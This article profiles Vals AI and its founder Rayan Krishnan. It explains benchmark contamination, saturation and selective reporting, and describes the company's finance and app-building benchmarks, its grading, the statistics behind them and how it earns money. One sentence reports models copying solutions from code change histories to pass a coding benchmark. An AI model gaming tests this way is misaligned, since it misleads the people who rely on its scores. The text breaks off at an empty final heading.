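# Rayan Krishnan and the founding of Vals AI as an independent evaluator of language models

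## Why did Rayan Krishnan start Vals AI?

Rayan Krishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Vals AI, a San Francisco company that tests large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text or code on request. Its tests cover professional work such as law, finance, tax and software. Krishnan founded the company with Langston Nashold, its chief technology officer, and Rez Havaei joined as founding engineer. They launched on 11 April 2024 with a public ranking of fifteen models, after a small preview earlier that year. At the time, the companies that build models, or "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly published results from their own tests of their own products. The founders argued that someone without a model to sell should do the testing.

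Krishnan and Nashold both studied computer science at Stanford. They had worked together on measurement problems years before the company existed, according to *Investing in Vals*, a post by a16z, the venture firm that led its 2026 funding round. Nashold's entry in *Vals AI*, a page on the start-up jobs site Wellfound, lists time at a Stanford lab run by the AI researcher Andrew Ng and at Meta, Nvidia and the trading firm Hudson River Trading.

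It is unclear whether the founders finished their master's degrees. tech360.tv's *Startup Aims to Revolutionise AI Testing with Independent Evaluation System* (2024) says two founders dropped out of an AI-focused programme to start the company, but QA Financial's *Industry on a mission*, published the same month, says Krishnan, Nashold and Havaei all completed it. Neither outlet quotes a founder about this. Dropping out seems slightly more likely because tech360.tv credits Bloomberg, whose newsletter the company links to as its launch announcement, and QA Financial got Havaei's first name wrong, but the evidence is thin.

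### How a benchmark score goes wrong

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For example, if every model answers the same hundred tax questions, you can compare them by a single number, how many each got right. That number can be misleading in several ways.

One problem with public benchmarks is contamination. Models train on text from the internet, so if a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have trained on them before the test. Suppose model A can answer 60% of tax questions unaided, but its training data included 20 of the benchmark's 100 questions with their answers. It gets those 20 right and 60% of the other 80, or 48, for a total of 68. Model B trained on none of the questions and can answer 65%, so it scores 65. An accounting firm that chose by score would buy model A, even though it is the weaker model.

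The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a bug report and writes a fix, which hidden automated tests check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over fifteen turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or the exact wording of the task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but didn't say how many points this added to their scores.

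Benchmarks also saturate, which means the leading models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. This can happen well below 100% if some of the problems are faulty. OpenAI had engineers check 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models kept failing, and at least 59.4% of them had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, only about three points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

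Developers can report results selectively even when a benchmark is sound, because they decide which results go into a launch announcement and under what conditions to run the tests. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) complained that announcements often leave out the better-designed leaderboards, and that big developers adjust benchmarks and leaderboard rules to raise their own scores.

### The case in 2024

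At the launch, Nashold told QA Financial that developers reported their own results with "a concerning amount of dataset cherry-picking", and that models were often inadvertently trained on the test questions. Some developers had also acknowledged problems with testing. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the model developer Cohere, had called it "a broken system", and Anthropic had conceded that it was still very limited.

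Krishnan's reported remarks were about whether the models suited real work at all. The usual benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, so a law firm could learn little from a good score about whether a model could find the relevant clause in a contract. According to the company's profile on Wellfound, the alternative was to pay people to read through the model's answers, which was slow and very expensive. Krishnan compared a model to a well-educated person who still needs further training to become an expert in a particular field, though the comparison survives only in tech360.tv's paraphrase. It is a hopeful comparison because it assumes the specialist training will work. It also explains why he wanted separate tests for each profession, since a good general degree is not enough to get someone hired as a tax adviser.

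Vals AI worked with outside experts to write its own multiple-choice and open-ended questions on contract law, corporate finance and tax. It added LegalBench, an existing open benchmark of legal reasoning, as a fourth domain. The results below come from *Benchmarks for Industry*, an article from Andrew Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The scores are for models that developers have long since replaced, so they don't show what models can do now.

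| Benchmark | What the questions covered | Highest score | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContractLaw | Finding, editing and checking contract terms | Claude 3 Opus, 74.0% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 67.6% |
| CorpFin | Extracting facts from a business loan agreement and reasoning about them | GPT-4, 64.8% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 61.4% |
| TaxEval | Half tax calculations, half tax and accounting knowledge | GPT-4, 54.5% | Claude 3 Sonnet, 37.1% |
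| LegalBench | Legal reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, 77.7% | Gemini Pro 1.0, 73.6% |

The percentages can't be compared across rows, because one set of questions may be harder than another, but the gaps between models are more informative. The gap between first and third place was four points on LegalBench and seventeen on tax. Google's Gemini Pro, third on LegalBench, scored just under 32% on tax, according to QA Financial. A firm that had picked a tax assistant from the open legal benchmark could have chosen badly, which was roughly the founders' point. But these were still exam questions, and the rankings didn't show that a model with a higher TaxEval score would be more useful in a tax office.

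The company kept some of the data secret to guard against contamination. Nashold said this applied to two of the four datasets. *Benchmarks for Industry* describes the datasets in general as not publicly available, but LegalBench is public, so Nashold's count seems more reliable.

### "Always a Higher Peak"

Two years later, Krishnan made the argument at greater length in *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026), a post of 13 August subtitled "Always a Higher Peak" that also announced new funding. *Series A* begins with how AI research makes progress, a process researchers call hill-climbing. They choose something they can measure, find where the model falls short, improve it and measure again. Krishnan credits every major advance in AI to this process, from image classification to software development. If he is right, benchmarks set the direction of research as well as measuring progress, and a field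 that runs out of good ones can no longer tell whether it is improving.

Krishnan also argues that the field is running out of benchmarks. Models now reach the top of a benchmark within months, faster than people can build new ones, and the questions leak into training data. He attributes this to investors spending trillions on building intelligence and comparatively little on measuring it. The companies that build the models also create or run many of the new benchmarks.

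The claim about speed holds up well, at least in programming. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026, recommending a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it. The episode also supports the point about who makes the tests, since OpenAI itself selected the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

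The claim about money is harder to assess. Krishnan gives no figure for spending on measurement, and a lopsided ratio wouldn't prove much anyway, because measuring a thing usually costs less than building it. He also doesn't try to show that more testing would change what people buy, build or release, which would matter more.

He argues that the shortage creates a problem for each of three groups. Labs have no credible way to show that their models are still improving. Businesses feel pressure to spend on AI but can't measure their return. Governments have to develop their own expertise in what the most advanced models can do, in cyber risk and in the pace of international competition.

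A company working out its return on AI needs to know how much of the output its staff will have to redo, and a benchmark's pass rate doesn't measure that. The non-profit evaluator METR asked people who maintain software projects to review model-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a program) that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. METR adds that the models had a single attempt, where a human programmer would usually get feedback and try again, and it still considers benchmarks useful as one piece of evidence among others.

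Much of Krishnan's 2024 case remains. He still objects that developers test their own models and that test questions leak, and he still wants tests drawn from professional work. Vals AI still uses secret data to score models on its own benchmarks. The arguments about speed and spending are new, as is the attention to governments. At the launch, Krishnan treated the labs as developers whose claims needed checking. In the essay, he also treats them as having a need that Vals AI can meet, which matters for whether the company can be neutral towards them.

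Krishnan writes that the founders predicted the shortage of benchmarks when they started Vals AI. Neither tech360.tv nor QA Financial reported such a prediction at the launch. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* credits them with an early and unfashionable view that independent measurement would become more valuable as models improved, but 8VC was writing in 2026 and, as an investor, has an interest in a favorable account.

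Under his own name, Krishnan says only that developers often produce or run the tests themselves, and his essay does not mention cherry-picking. Vals AI's unsigned web page, *About Vals*, repeats much of the essay almost word for word, but also accuses developers of showing "cherry-picked examples" and of tuning their test set-ups to score well. Nashold made the same accusation in 2024.

### What developers change between releases

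The difference matters, because the record supports Krishnan's milder version better than the company's. The person who wrote OpenAI's post on SWE-bench Verified went through the test settings that developers have published, in *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a LessWrong essay of May 2026. Anthropic changed its method in nearly every release:

- For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it ran 489 of the 500 problems and gave the model three tools, one of them for planning.
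- For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning.
- For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 runs. Opus 4.5 had been an average of five.
- For Opus 4.7 it went back to five runs, with reasoning at maximum effort.

OpenAI was steadier, but from its o3-mini model onwards it used only 477 of the 500 problems, which alone can change a score. A model that solves 382 problems scores 76.4% out of 500, but 80.1% out of 477 if it would have failed all 23 omitted problems. The true effect was probably smaller than in this extreme case, but 3.7 points is more than half the progress the whole industry made on the benchmark in the six months before OpenAI dropped it.

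So scores that people routinely compare often aren't comparable. This doesn't show that anyone chose the settings to flatter a model, and several of the changes are evidence against it. Averaging over 25 runs makes a score steadier but not higher, and turning off reasoning would tend to lower it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI at one stage let a model answer each question 64 times and counted its most common answer. For the next model it cut that to eight, which if anything made the test harder. When it later gave GPT-5 extra tools on AIME, it warned in a footnote against comparing the results with those of models without tools. The LessWrong essay gives an innocent explanation that fits most of this, which is that the weeks before a launch are chaotic, some runs fail, and nobody wants to delay a release to repeat them.

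An outside tester has to make the same choices. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, another independent evaluator, describes how decisions and bugs at every stage of testing can shift the final score. But an outsider can make each choice once and apply it to every developer. Vals AI does this with public benchmarks by running every model in the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits. This still isn't perfectly fair, because developers train some models to work with particular tools. The LessWrong essay suggests publishing two scores, one from a standard harness and one from the developer's own. Krishnan also overstates things a little when he writes that the AI market lacks independent measurement institutions, since Epoch AI and METR exist, though the LessWrong essay notes that people usually cite other numbers.

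Krishnan's diagnosis leaves out the possibility that the questions themselves are bad. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct work and others accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI's engineers could find the broken tasks because they could read them. Nobody outside Vals AI can check the test sets it keeps secret, so although secrecy protects its scores from contamination, customers have to rely on the company to catch its own mistakes.

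## Do Vals AI's tests show a gap between claims and reliable work?

Vals AI's tests do show a gap, although it has narrowed quickly. In 2025 the best model failed about half of a set of research questions meant for junior financial analysts. Early in 2026 the best model built web apps in which almost four features in ten didn't work. Models have since become much better at both, and Vals AI has made both tests harder, so the current scores understate the progress. The remaining problem is mostly reliability, because a model that does well on average can still fail at a particular job.

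### Research in company filings

*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) describes a test of 537 questions about public companies. Finance professionals from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms helped sort an analyst's work into nine categories, then wrote the questions and answers. An easy question asks for a company's revenue in one quarter. A hard one asks how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions, given its cash and a fixed limit on borrowing. Another expert checked each question. The writers concentrated on documents from 2024 or later, which most of the models had not seen in training.

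The model works as an agent, going through the task in many steps and using tools. It can search Google and EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings, and save web pages and extract information from them. Another model then grades the answer against a rubric, a list of the points in the expert's answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the rubrics, and the authors reviewed each one by hand. An answer counts as correct only if it includes every point and does not contradict the expert.

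OpenAI's o3 came first with 46.8%, at an average cost of $3.79 per question. The paper stresses that no model passed 50%, but that result depends on giving each of the nine categories equal weight. The three easy categories hold more than half of the questions but make up only a third of the score. By share of questions answered correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first with 52.0% and o3 second with 51.4%. Equal weighting is reasonable because simple look-ups are a weak test of how well an agent does research, but "about half" is a safer summary of the top results than "less than half".

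Human experts took 16.8 minutes per question, at a cost of $25.66, while the o3 agent took about three minutes and cost $3.79. But these figures leave out the time it takes to review the agent's answers and find the wrong ones. Suppose a bank uses o3 on a similar mix of questions and an analyst redoes the 48.6% that it gets wrong. Averaged over all questions, the analyst's corrections add $12.47 per question, for a total of $16.26. That is $9.40 less than the cost of using experts alone, enough to pay for about six minutes of checking per answer. If checking takes longer than that, the bank would spend less without the model.

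Scores then rose fast. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 led Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026) with 64.37%, the closest comparison with o3's 46.8%. That month Vals AI released a harder version, *Finance Agent v2* (2026), with new questions and stricter rounding tolerances. Opus 4.7 scored only 51.51% on it, about thirteen points lower because the test had changed.

Version 2 also changed the grading. Each question has several checks, some of which are "dealbreakers", the facts or figures an answer needs to be useful. An answer that misses a dealbreaker scores zero, while one that misses only smaller points earns partial credit. A jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grades the answers, and each model being tested takes the test three times.

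By late October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 with 65.40%. When an answer had to pass every check, the best score was 55.79%, so even the best model made an error or omission in more than 40% of its answers. The averages also combine different kinds of work. The best score was 84.8% for analysing company earnings but 34.5% for financial modelling, where an analyst might project a company's cash flows to estimate its value. Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1.

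### Building an app from a page of instructions

Krishnan has described Vibe Code Bench more fully than Vals AI's other tests. In it, a model must build a complete web application from a short description. Krishnan (2025) argues in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench* that earlier coding benchmarks mostly measured how well AI helps engineers with isolated problems. He thought the more powerful use was letting people who can't program make their own software, and that nobody was measuring it.

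*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 descriptions of apps for a model to build, each less than a page long and free of technical detail. Some are for personal apps, such as a habit tracker, and others are for business tools, such as a system for approving purchases. The model gets five hours, a computer, a database, and test versions of payment and email services. A second AI agent then opens the finished app in a browser and uses it as a customer would. In one test of a social media app, for example, the agent creates an account, writes a post, comments on it and signs out. There are 964 such tests, made up of 10,131 smaller steps.

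Programmers usually check a program with unit tests, short pieces of code that call a particular part of the program and compare the result with a fixed answer. These tests take few resources to run and give the same result each time. But a unit test has to refer to the program's parts by name, and a model building from scratch chooses its own names and structure. Vals AI could have specified the structure in advance, but then the instructions would no longer have resembled what a non-programmer would write. Krishnan chose to keep the instructions realistic and accepted somewhat less predictable testing.

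The test wasn't fully realistic either. Tran and colleagues had to tell every model which programming framework and database to use, because otherwise the apps varied too much to grade at scale. The instructions also remind the model to test its app before submitting it, which a beginner might not think to ask for. Krishnan wanted lost points to result only from the model's errors, which is a reasonable aim for comparing models. But the extra instructions probably make the scores somewhat higher than a beginner would get with a one-line request.

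Krishnan ruled out human graders because they are too slow and expensive to keep up with new models, especially in expert fields. The automated tester at first cost $10 to $20 per app, often more than it had cost to build the app with the model. The cost has since fallen to about $2, according to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026).

He also doubted that people were the better judges, since the agent sometimes found a working feature that a human tester had missed. To check, Tran and colleagues had people and models test the same 18 apps. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 89% to 94% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader at the time, agreed with the humans on 86.4%, while GPT-5.2 agreed with them on only 36.1%, which is worse than chance. So automated grading can work, but only if someone has compared the grader with people first, and Vals AI still needs some human graders.

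#### The pass mark

Originally, a feature passed if at least 90% of its steps worked. Krishnan writes that he chose this threshold because human testers agreed with each other about 90% of the time. Tran and colleagues add that it allows for small errors. However, a feature with a serious error can also pass. For example, a ten-step test might have a customer sign in, fill a basket, pay and get a receipt. If only the payment step fails, the feature passes even though the shop can't take money.

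On 23 November 2026 Vals AI raised the pass mark to 100%. It re-graded the apps that 51 models had already made, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. In June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) had reported a score of 90.35% for that model, which fell to 75.30% after re-grading.

Vals AI also changed the testing agent, removed impossible steps and added a second judge that can overturn a failure. The last two changes should have raised scores, so the new pass mark probably accounts for most of the drop. About one in six of the features that had passed in June no longer passed. The scores above 90% accurately showed that nearly everything worked, but a person who wants to use the app would also care about the parts that didn't.

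#### The results

In the 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest, with 61.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.6%. On 3 December 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 83.52%, even under the stricter rule. The top score had risen by almost 22 percentage points in less than a year.

The 2024 leaderboards suggested that a model's score on one kind of work is a poor guide to its score on another, and Tran and colleagues' paper has stronger evidence of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, were only 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing, but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench, which tests app building. Tran and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate the point, and the results could differ without anyone having cheated because the two tasks are different.

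The five best models built 250 apps, of which 32 scored zero and only 22 were perfect. In most of GPT-5.3-Codex's apps, either nearly everything worked or almost nothing did, so a customer would rarely have received an app that scored near the model's 61.8% average. The model scored 82% on the easy apps and 13% on the hard ones, though there were only eight hard ones.

Models that opened their own apps in a browser more often while building them tended to score higher. The correlation across the 16 models was 0.72, and it persisted after adjusting for how long each model worked. You would expect this if many failures were mistakes that a quick look would have caught, but it doesn't prove that checking caused the better scores, since stronger models may also be more careful.

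Krishnan overstates what a perfect score would show when he writes that 100% would signal that anyone could call on a team of software engineers for a fraction of the price. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure security, design or whether another programmer could maintain the code, all of which matter in an engineering team's work.

### How much of a score is luck?

Every benchmark is a sample of the work that someone might ask for, and a different sample would have given a different score. Suppose a model gets 58 out of 100 pass/fail questions right. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in the result, is

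√(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either way runs from about 48% to 68%. With 400 questions the standard error would be half as large, about 2.5 points, so it takes four times the work to halve the error.

On Vibe Code Bench, the features of one app tend to succeed or fail together. If the app won't let anyone sign in, most of its other features will fail too. Tran and colleagues therefore treat the 50 apps in the scored set as the sample, rather than the 473 separate tests. They calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the app scores, a measure of how widely those scores vary, by the square root of 50. For GPT-5.3-Codex this gives 4.7 points. Treating each test as independent would have given about 2.2 points and made the ranking look about twice as precise as it was.

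GPT-5.3-Codex's four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was too small to show which was better. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points. The true figure may be smaller, because both models built the same apps and probably found some of the same ones hard. But the 43-point gap between Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

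Error bars like these don't account for the choice of grading rules. Claude Fable 5's score fell 15 points when Vals AI changed its grading, about three times the standard error for the best model in the paper. The pass mark can matter more than the sample size when you're judging whether a model is good enough for a job.

### Average accuracy and reliability

Two models with the same average score can differ in how far a company can rely on them. If both score 50%, model A might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the others, while model B has an even chance at every task, every time. A company can learn which jobs model A does well and rely on it for those. With model B it has to check everything, and if it needs three jobs done, the chance that all three are right is only one in eight.

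In a small study of six app descriptions, Tran and colleagues had three models build each app five times and had the automated tester grade a fixed set of apps five times. Most of the variation came from the building and little from the grading, so someone who asks for the same app twice may get one that works and one that doesn't.

Reliability also depends on the length of the job. If a report contains ten facts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole report is right only about 60% of the time. An all-pass score, such as the 55.79% on Finance Agent v2, is therefore more useful to an employer than a score with partial credit. It is still an average over many questions, so an employer with one kind of work will learn more from the score for that category.

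### The Vals Index

Vals AI also combines its results into a single number. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) averages the benchmarks within finance, coding, law and tax, then weights each sector by its share of US output:

(8.0 × finance + 5.6 × coding + 1.2 × law + 0.5 × tax) / 15.3

On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 70.06%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 69.45% and Gemini 4 Neon with 69.23%. Less than one percentage point separates the three, and a business that relied on these differences could choose the wrong model, because finance and coding make up 89% of the index.

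| Benchmark | Share of the index | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | 26.1% | 69.5% | 68.6% |
| Financial models in Excel | 26.1% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 12.2% | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| Vibe Code Bench | 12.2% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Code Migration (moving software to another language) | 12.2% | 85.8% | 75.8% |
| Legal Research Bench | 3.9% | 46.2% | 56.3% |
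| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 3.9% | 5.0% | 19.6% |
| Tax Agent Bench | 3.3% | 32.1% | 54.9% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index even though it scores only 5.0% on Harvey's benchmark, which asks for long pieces of legal work. If it had scored zero on both legal tests, it would have lost only two points overall. If the four sectors had equal weights, Gemini 4 Neon would lead by 59.5% to 52.3%. Vals AI calls the weighting "a vast oversimplification", but it suits someone who wants a rough idea of AI's effect on the whole economy. For a tax firm, the last row is more useful than the total.

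The index is also a poor guide to progress over time, because Vals AI keeps changing what goes into it. It dropped a case-law benchmark in May 2026 and SWE-bench Verified in August because the leading models had saturated both. Claude Fable 5 scored 75.15% in June, five points above its successor's score in November, but on an easier set of tests. Dropping saturated benchmarks is good practice, but it means the leading models will always seem to have room to improve, and a steady score of about 70% isn't evidence that they have stopped improving.

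The index doesn't include human scores, so low scores in law don't show that a lawyer would do better. Vals AI did compare legal AI tools with a control group of lawyers in two 2025 studies. In the October study, which covered legal research, the AI tools were more accurate than the lawyers.

The earlier study, published in February, let vendors opt out of some kinds of task, which makes its results harder to interpret. If a tool would score 90% on summarising documents but 50% on editing contracts, its vendor could enter it only for summarising. Readers would then see only the 90% score, even if they needed a tool for editing contracts.

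## Who pays Vals AI, and for what?

Vals AI sells to businesses that use AI and to the labs that build the models, according to *Vals AI* (2026), a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Customers pay for access to a testing platform and for the volume of tests they run. The public doesn't see most of this work, but anyone can read the company's leaderboards for free. Vals AI also assesses AI vendors' products and supplies benchmarks to the US government, but it isn't public whether anyone pays for either.

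| Who deals with Vals AI | What they get | What the public sees | Do they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | Private tests of models or of their own applications | Usually nothing | Yes, at negotiated prices |
| Model developers | Private tests and unpublished practice tasks | Leaderboard scores for their models | Yes, at negotiated prices |
| Vendors of AI applications | An assessment of the finished product | A report with scores | Unknown |
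| Government bodies | Benchmarks, data and briefings | Some results and studies | Unknown |

### Testing a company's own work

An accounting firm building an assistant to answer clients' tax questions could test it with Vals AI. The company's *Quickstart*, a guide for new customers, describes the process. The firm's staff create a set of questions, called a test suite, and attach one or more checks to each question. The guide's example is "What is QSBS?", which refers to qualified small business stock, a type of share that can earn its owner a US tax break. Only a C corporation, the usual legal form for large American companies, can issue this stock, so one check looks for the words "C Corporation" in the answer. Another covers grammar. Checks can also look for invented facts or unsafe content, and the firm can write its own scoring program.

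Next, the firm chooses what to test. It can run several models from the platform to help decide which one to build on. It can also connect its own application, an option Vals AI offers for products that do a lot of processing around the model. Testing the application is closer to what clients will see, because it may search the firm's files or call a model several times before it answers. Or the firm can upload answers it already has and use the platform only for grading, so the application never leaves its own computers.

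The usefulness of the results depends on the quality of the checks. A sample answer in Vals AI's developer documentation wrongly defines an MFN ("most favoured nation") clause as one that lets a party change a contract without the other's consent. The clause actually entitles a party to terms as good as anyone else gets. The answer would still pass checks for brevity, grammar and relevance. Someone who knows contract law has to write the check that would catch the mistake. Sacra expects customers in law, finance and healthcare to need a lot of this expert help, which could leave Vals AI doing custom projects at lower profit margins than a software company would like.

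The platform flags low-confidence grades from the grading model and sends them to human reviewers, according to Sacra. The team can then see how often the reviewers agreed with each other and with the automatic grader, as Vals AI's *Human Review* explains. If the accounting firm tests three models on 200 questions with three checks each, it gets 1,800 grades. If the platform flags 5% of them, people have to review only 90. But if 3% of the other 1,710 are wrong, about 51 mistakes get through. The firm should therefore have people review a random sample of the unflagged grades too.

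A company that only wants to choose a model may need Vals AI once. For continuing use, the platform can also run a test suite whenever a programmer proposes a change to an application, or score a live product's answers as it produces them. Sacra sees these services as the clearest way for Vals AI to turn occasional projects into continuing contracts. They compete with products such as Braintrust and LangSmith, which many teams already use to monitor their applications. A team could choose a model from Vals AI's free leaderboards and then pay a competitor for everything else.

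### Vals Smith

For software teams, much of the test-writing can be automatic. Vals Smith, which became generally available in August 2026, builds a benchmark from changes that a company's programmers have already made to their code. Vals AI's *Turn Your GitHub Repository into A Custom Benchmark* describes the process:

1. The customer connects a repository, which holds a project's code and its history.
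2. Vals Smith finds past changes that the team accepted and that are clear enough to test.
3. It turns each change into a task, with a description of the problem, hidden tests and the code as it was before the change.
4. It checks that the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place.
5. Each model or coding agent gets the description and the old code, but not the fix. It completes the task if the hidden tests pass and everything that worked before still works.

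Suppose an online shop once had a bug that left tax out of refunds. The hidden test might refund a taxed order and check the total. A model that repairs the refund but breaks the checkout would fail the task. The final score is the percentage of tasks the model completes.

This is much like SWE-bench, but with the customer's own code. If the repository is private, a model is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training, so contamination is much less of a problem than on a public benchmark. The fourth step proves that each task has a solution, but the hidden tests could still reject a different, equally correct solution, which is one of the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Vals Smith also leaves out changes whose purpose is unclear, although programmers often get vague requests.

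A small repository may not have enough tasks to distinguish similar models. A model that completes 24 of 40 tasks scores 60%, with a standard error of about eight points, so the team couldn't tell whether it was really better than one that scored 55%.

Customers also have to trust Vals AI with their code. The company promises that no other service can access it, but testing a lab's hosted model presumably still involves sending the code to that lab, since the model has to receive the code to work on it. Sacra expects some cautious buyers to prefer testing tools from a provider they already use.

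Krishnan offers new users 120 free credits, but he doesn't say what a credit buys or what additional credits cost. Listed users include the web-hosting firm Vercel and the legal AI company Harvey, whose own benchmark counts towards the Vals Index.

### Model developers and AI vendors

Labs can buy private testing too, and Vals AI licenses its private validation sets to companies for internal use. 8VC, which led the company's first funding round, writes that labs use Vals AI to see how their models perform on real work. Krishnan doesn't name any lab as a paying customer. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have cited Vals AI's results in model cards, the documents labs publish about their models. These citations don't show that the labs are customers, because a lab can cite a public score without buying anything.

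Vendors want evidence to show their own customers. Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) is a public report on a legal research product, one of four that the company compared in its October 2025 study, according to its *Industry Reports*. Alexi scored 77% overall, compared with an average of 76% for all participants and 69% for the lawyers. The report lists seven "key strengths" and no weaknesses. The first is "top-tier accuracy", although Alexi's accuracy of 80% was exactly average. Two others, its training on case law and its design for in-house lawyers, are product features rather than test results.

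Alexi then issued a press release that presented the study as independent validation and proof that Alexi was a leading legal AI platform. It isn't public whether Alexi paid for the report. The scores are useful either way, but the commentary reads like marketing, and a law firm would do better to ignore it.

Vals AI's original plan for vendors was more ambitious. In Wellfound's *Vals AI careers*, the company describes building "infrastructure + certification" to audit AI applications automatically and verify that they are ready to use. It now sells the infrastructure, but its reports don't certify applications. A certificate needs a pass mark, and Alexi's report doesn't set one, so readers have to decide whether 77% is good enough. A certificate would also need regular renewal, because vendors keep changing their products.

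Sacra thinks the reports could still lead to something close to certification, since buyers in regulated industries want outside evidence before they sign a contract. Both 8VC and a16z compare Vals AI to UL, which certifies the safety of electrical products, but for now the comparison fits the company's original plan better than its current business.

### How free leaderboards help to sell private tests

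Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* shows every visitor each model's score, cost and speed. The company runs all of these tests itself, which is expensive. At 2025 prices, one run of OpenAI's o3 through all 537 questions of the original finance benchmark would have cost about $2,000, and Vals AI tests many models on many benchmarks. It also needs experts to write the questions.

Sacra's analysts think the leaderboards pay for themselves by attracting customers. In their account, press coverage of the results leads businesses and labs to trust Vals AI, and some of them buy private tests. They say these customers bring tasks and expertise that improve the public benchmarks, which then attract more coverage. In *Series A*, Krishnan mentions the labs' citations and the growth in customers in the same paragraph but doesn't say that one caused the other.

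The first half of this account is plausible, because a company that sells its judgement needs to show that its judgement is good. The second half is more doubtful, because Sacra gives no example of a paying customer's data improving a public benchmark, and a bank or hospital might not want its data used that way. The advantage could also shrink as rivals publish similar rankings. Artificial Analysis, the closest competitor, has already moved into legal work and financial analysis.

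### Government work

Krishnan writes that Vals AI has supported the US Department of Commerce and members of Congress working on AI policy. On 28 July 2026 the company announced that it was supplying benchmarks and data to the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now called CAISSI) would use them to test models before and after release, according to Vals AI's *Independent AI evaluation for government*.

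Neither side has said publicly whether NIST pays for this. The announcement includes a disclaimer that NIST's use of a product doesn't imply that NIST endorses it or that it is the best available. Scale AI, a competitor of Vals AI, also supplies the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes Scale AI's test of chemistry risks.

Vals AI has also joined NIST's Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a research group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to contribute can apply, though NIST screens applicants. Members may describe their role only in NIST-approved wording, which includes a statement that NIST doesn't endorse any product. Membership gives Vals AI a say in how people measure AI, but it isn't evidence that the company's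 own tests are good.

Public Benefits Bench is the most concrete of the public-sector projects. It tests whether models can answer questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Vals AI built it with the Center for Civic Futures and Code for America, and SNAP policy experts validated the scenarios and the criteria for a good answer. Claude Opus 5 led with 77%, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 74% and Gemini 4 Argon with 70%.

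The benchmark has 459 scenarios covering all 50 states, an average of about nine per state. That is enough for a rough comparison of models, but not enough for a state agency to judge whether a model is reliable on that state's rules. Vals AI presents the project as a public good and doesn't say who funded it. Sacra also sees a commercial opportunity, because similar tests for unemployment insurance or veterans' benefits could win government contracts.

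Other projects are further from what a government agency would normally buy. In one study, Vals AI simulated 648 conversations between teenagers and AI models, and 27.5% of the conversations failed at least one critical safety check. It is also working on ways to evaluate military AI with Virginia Tech and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In November, Vals AI and one of its investors jointly released an analysis of AI financial advice, according to NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026).

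### Funding and revenue

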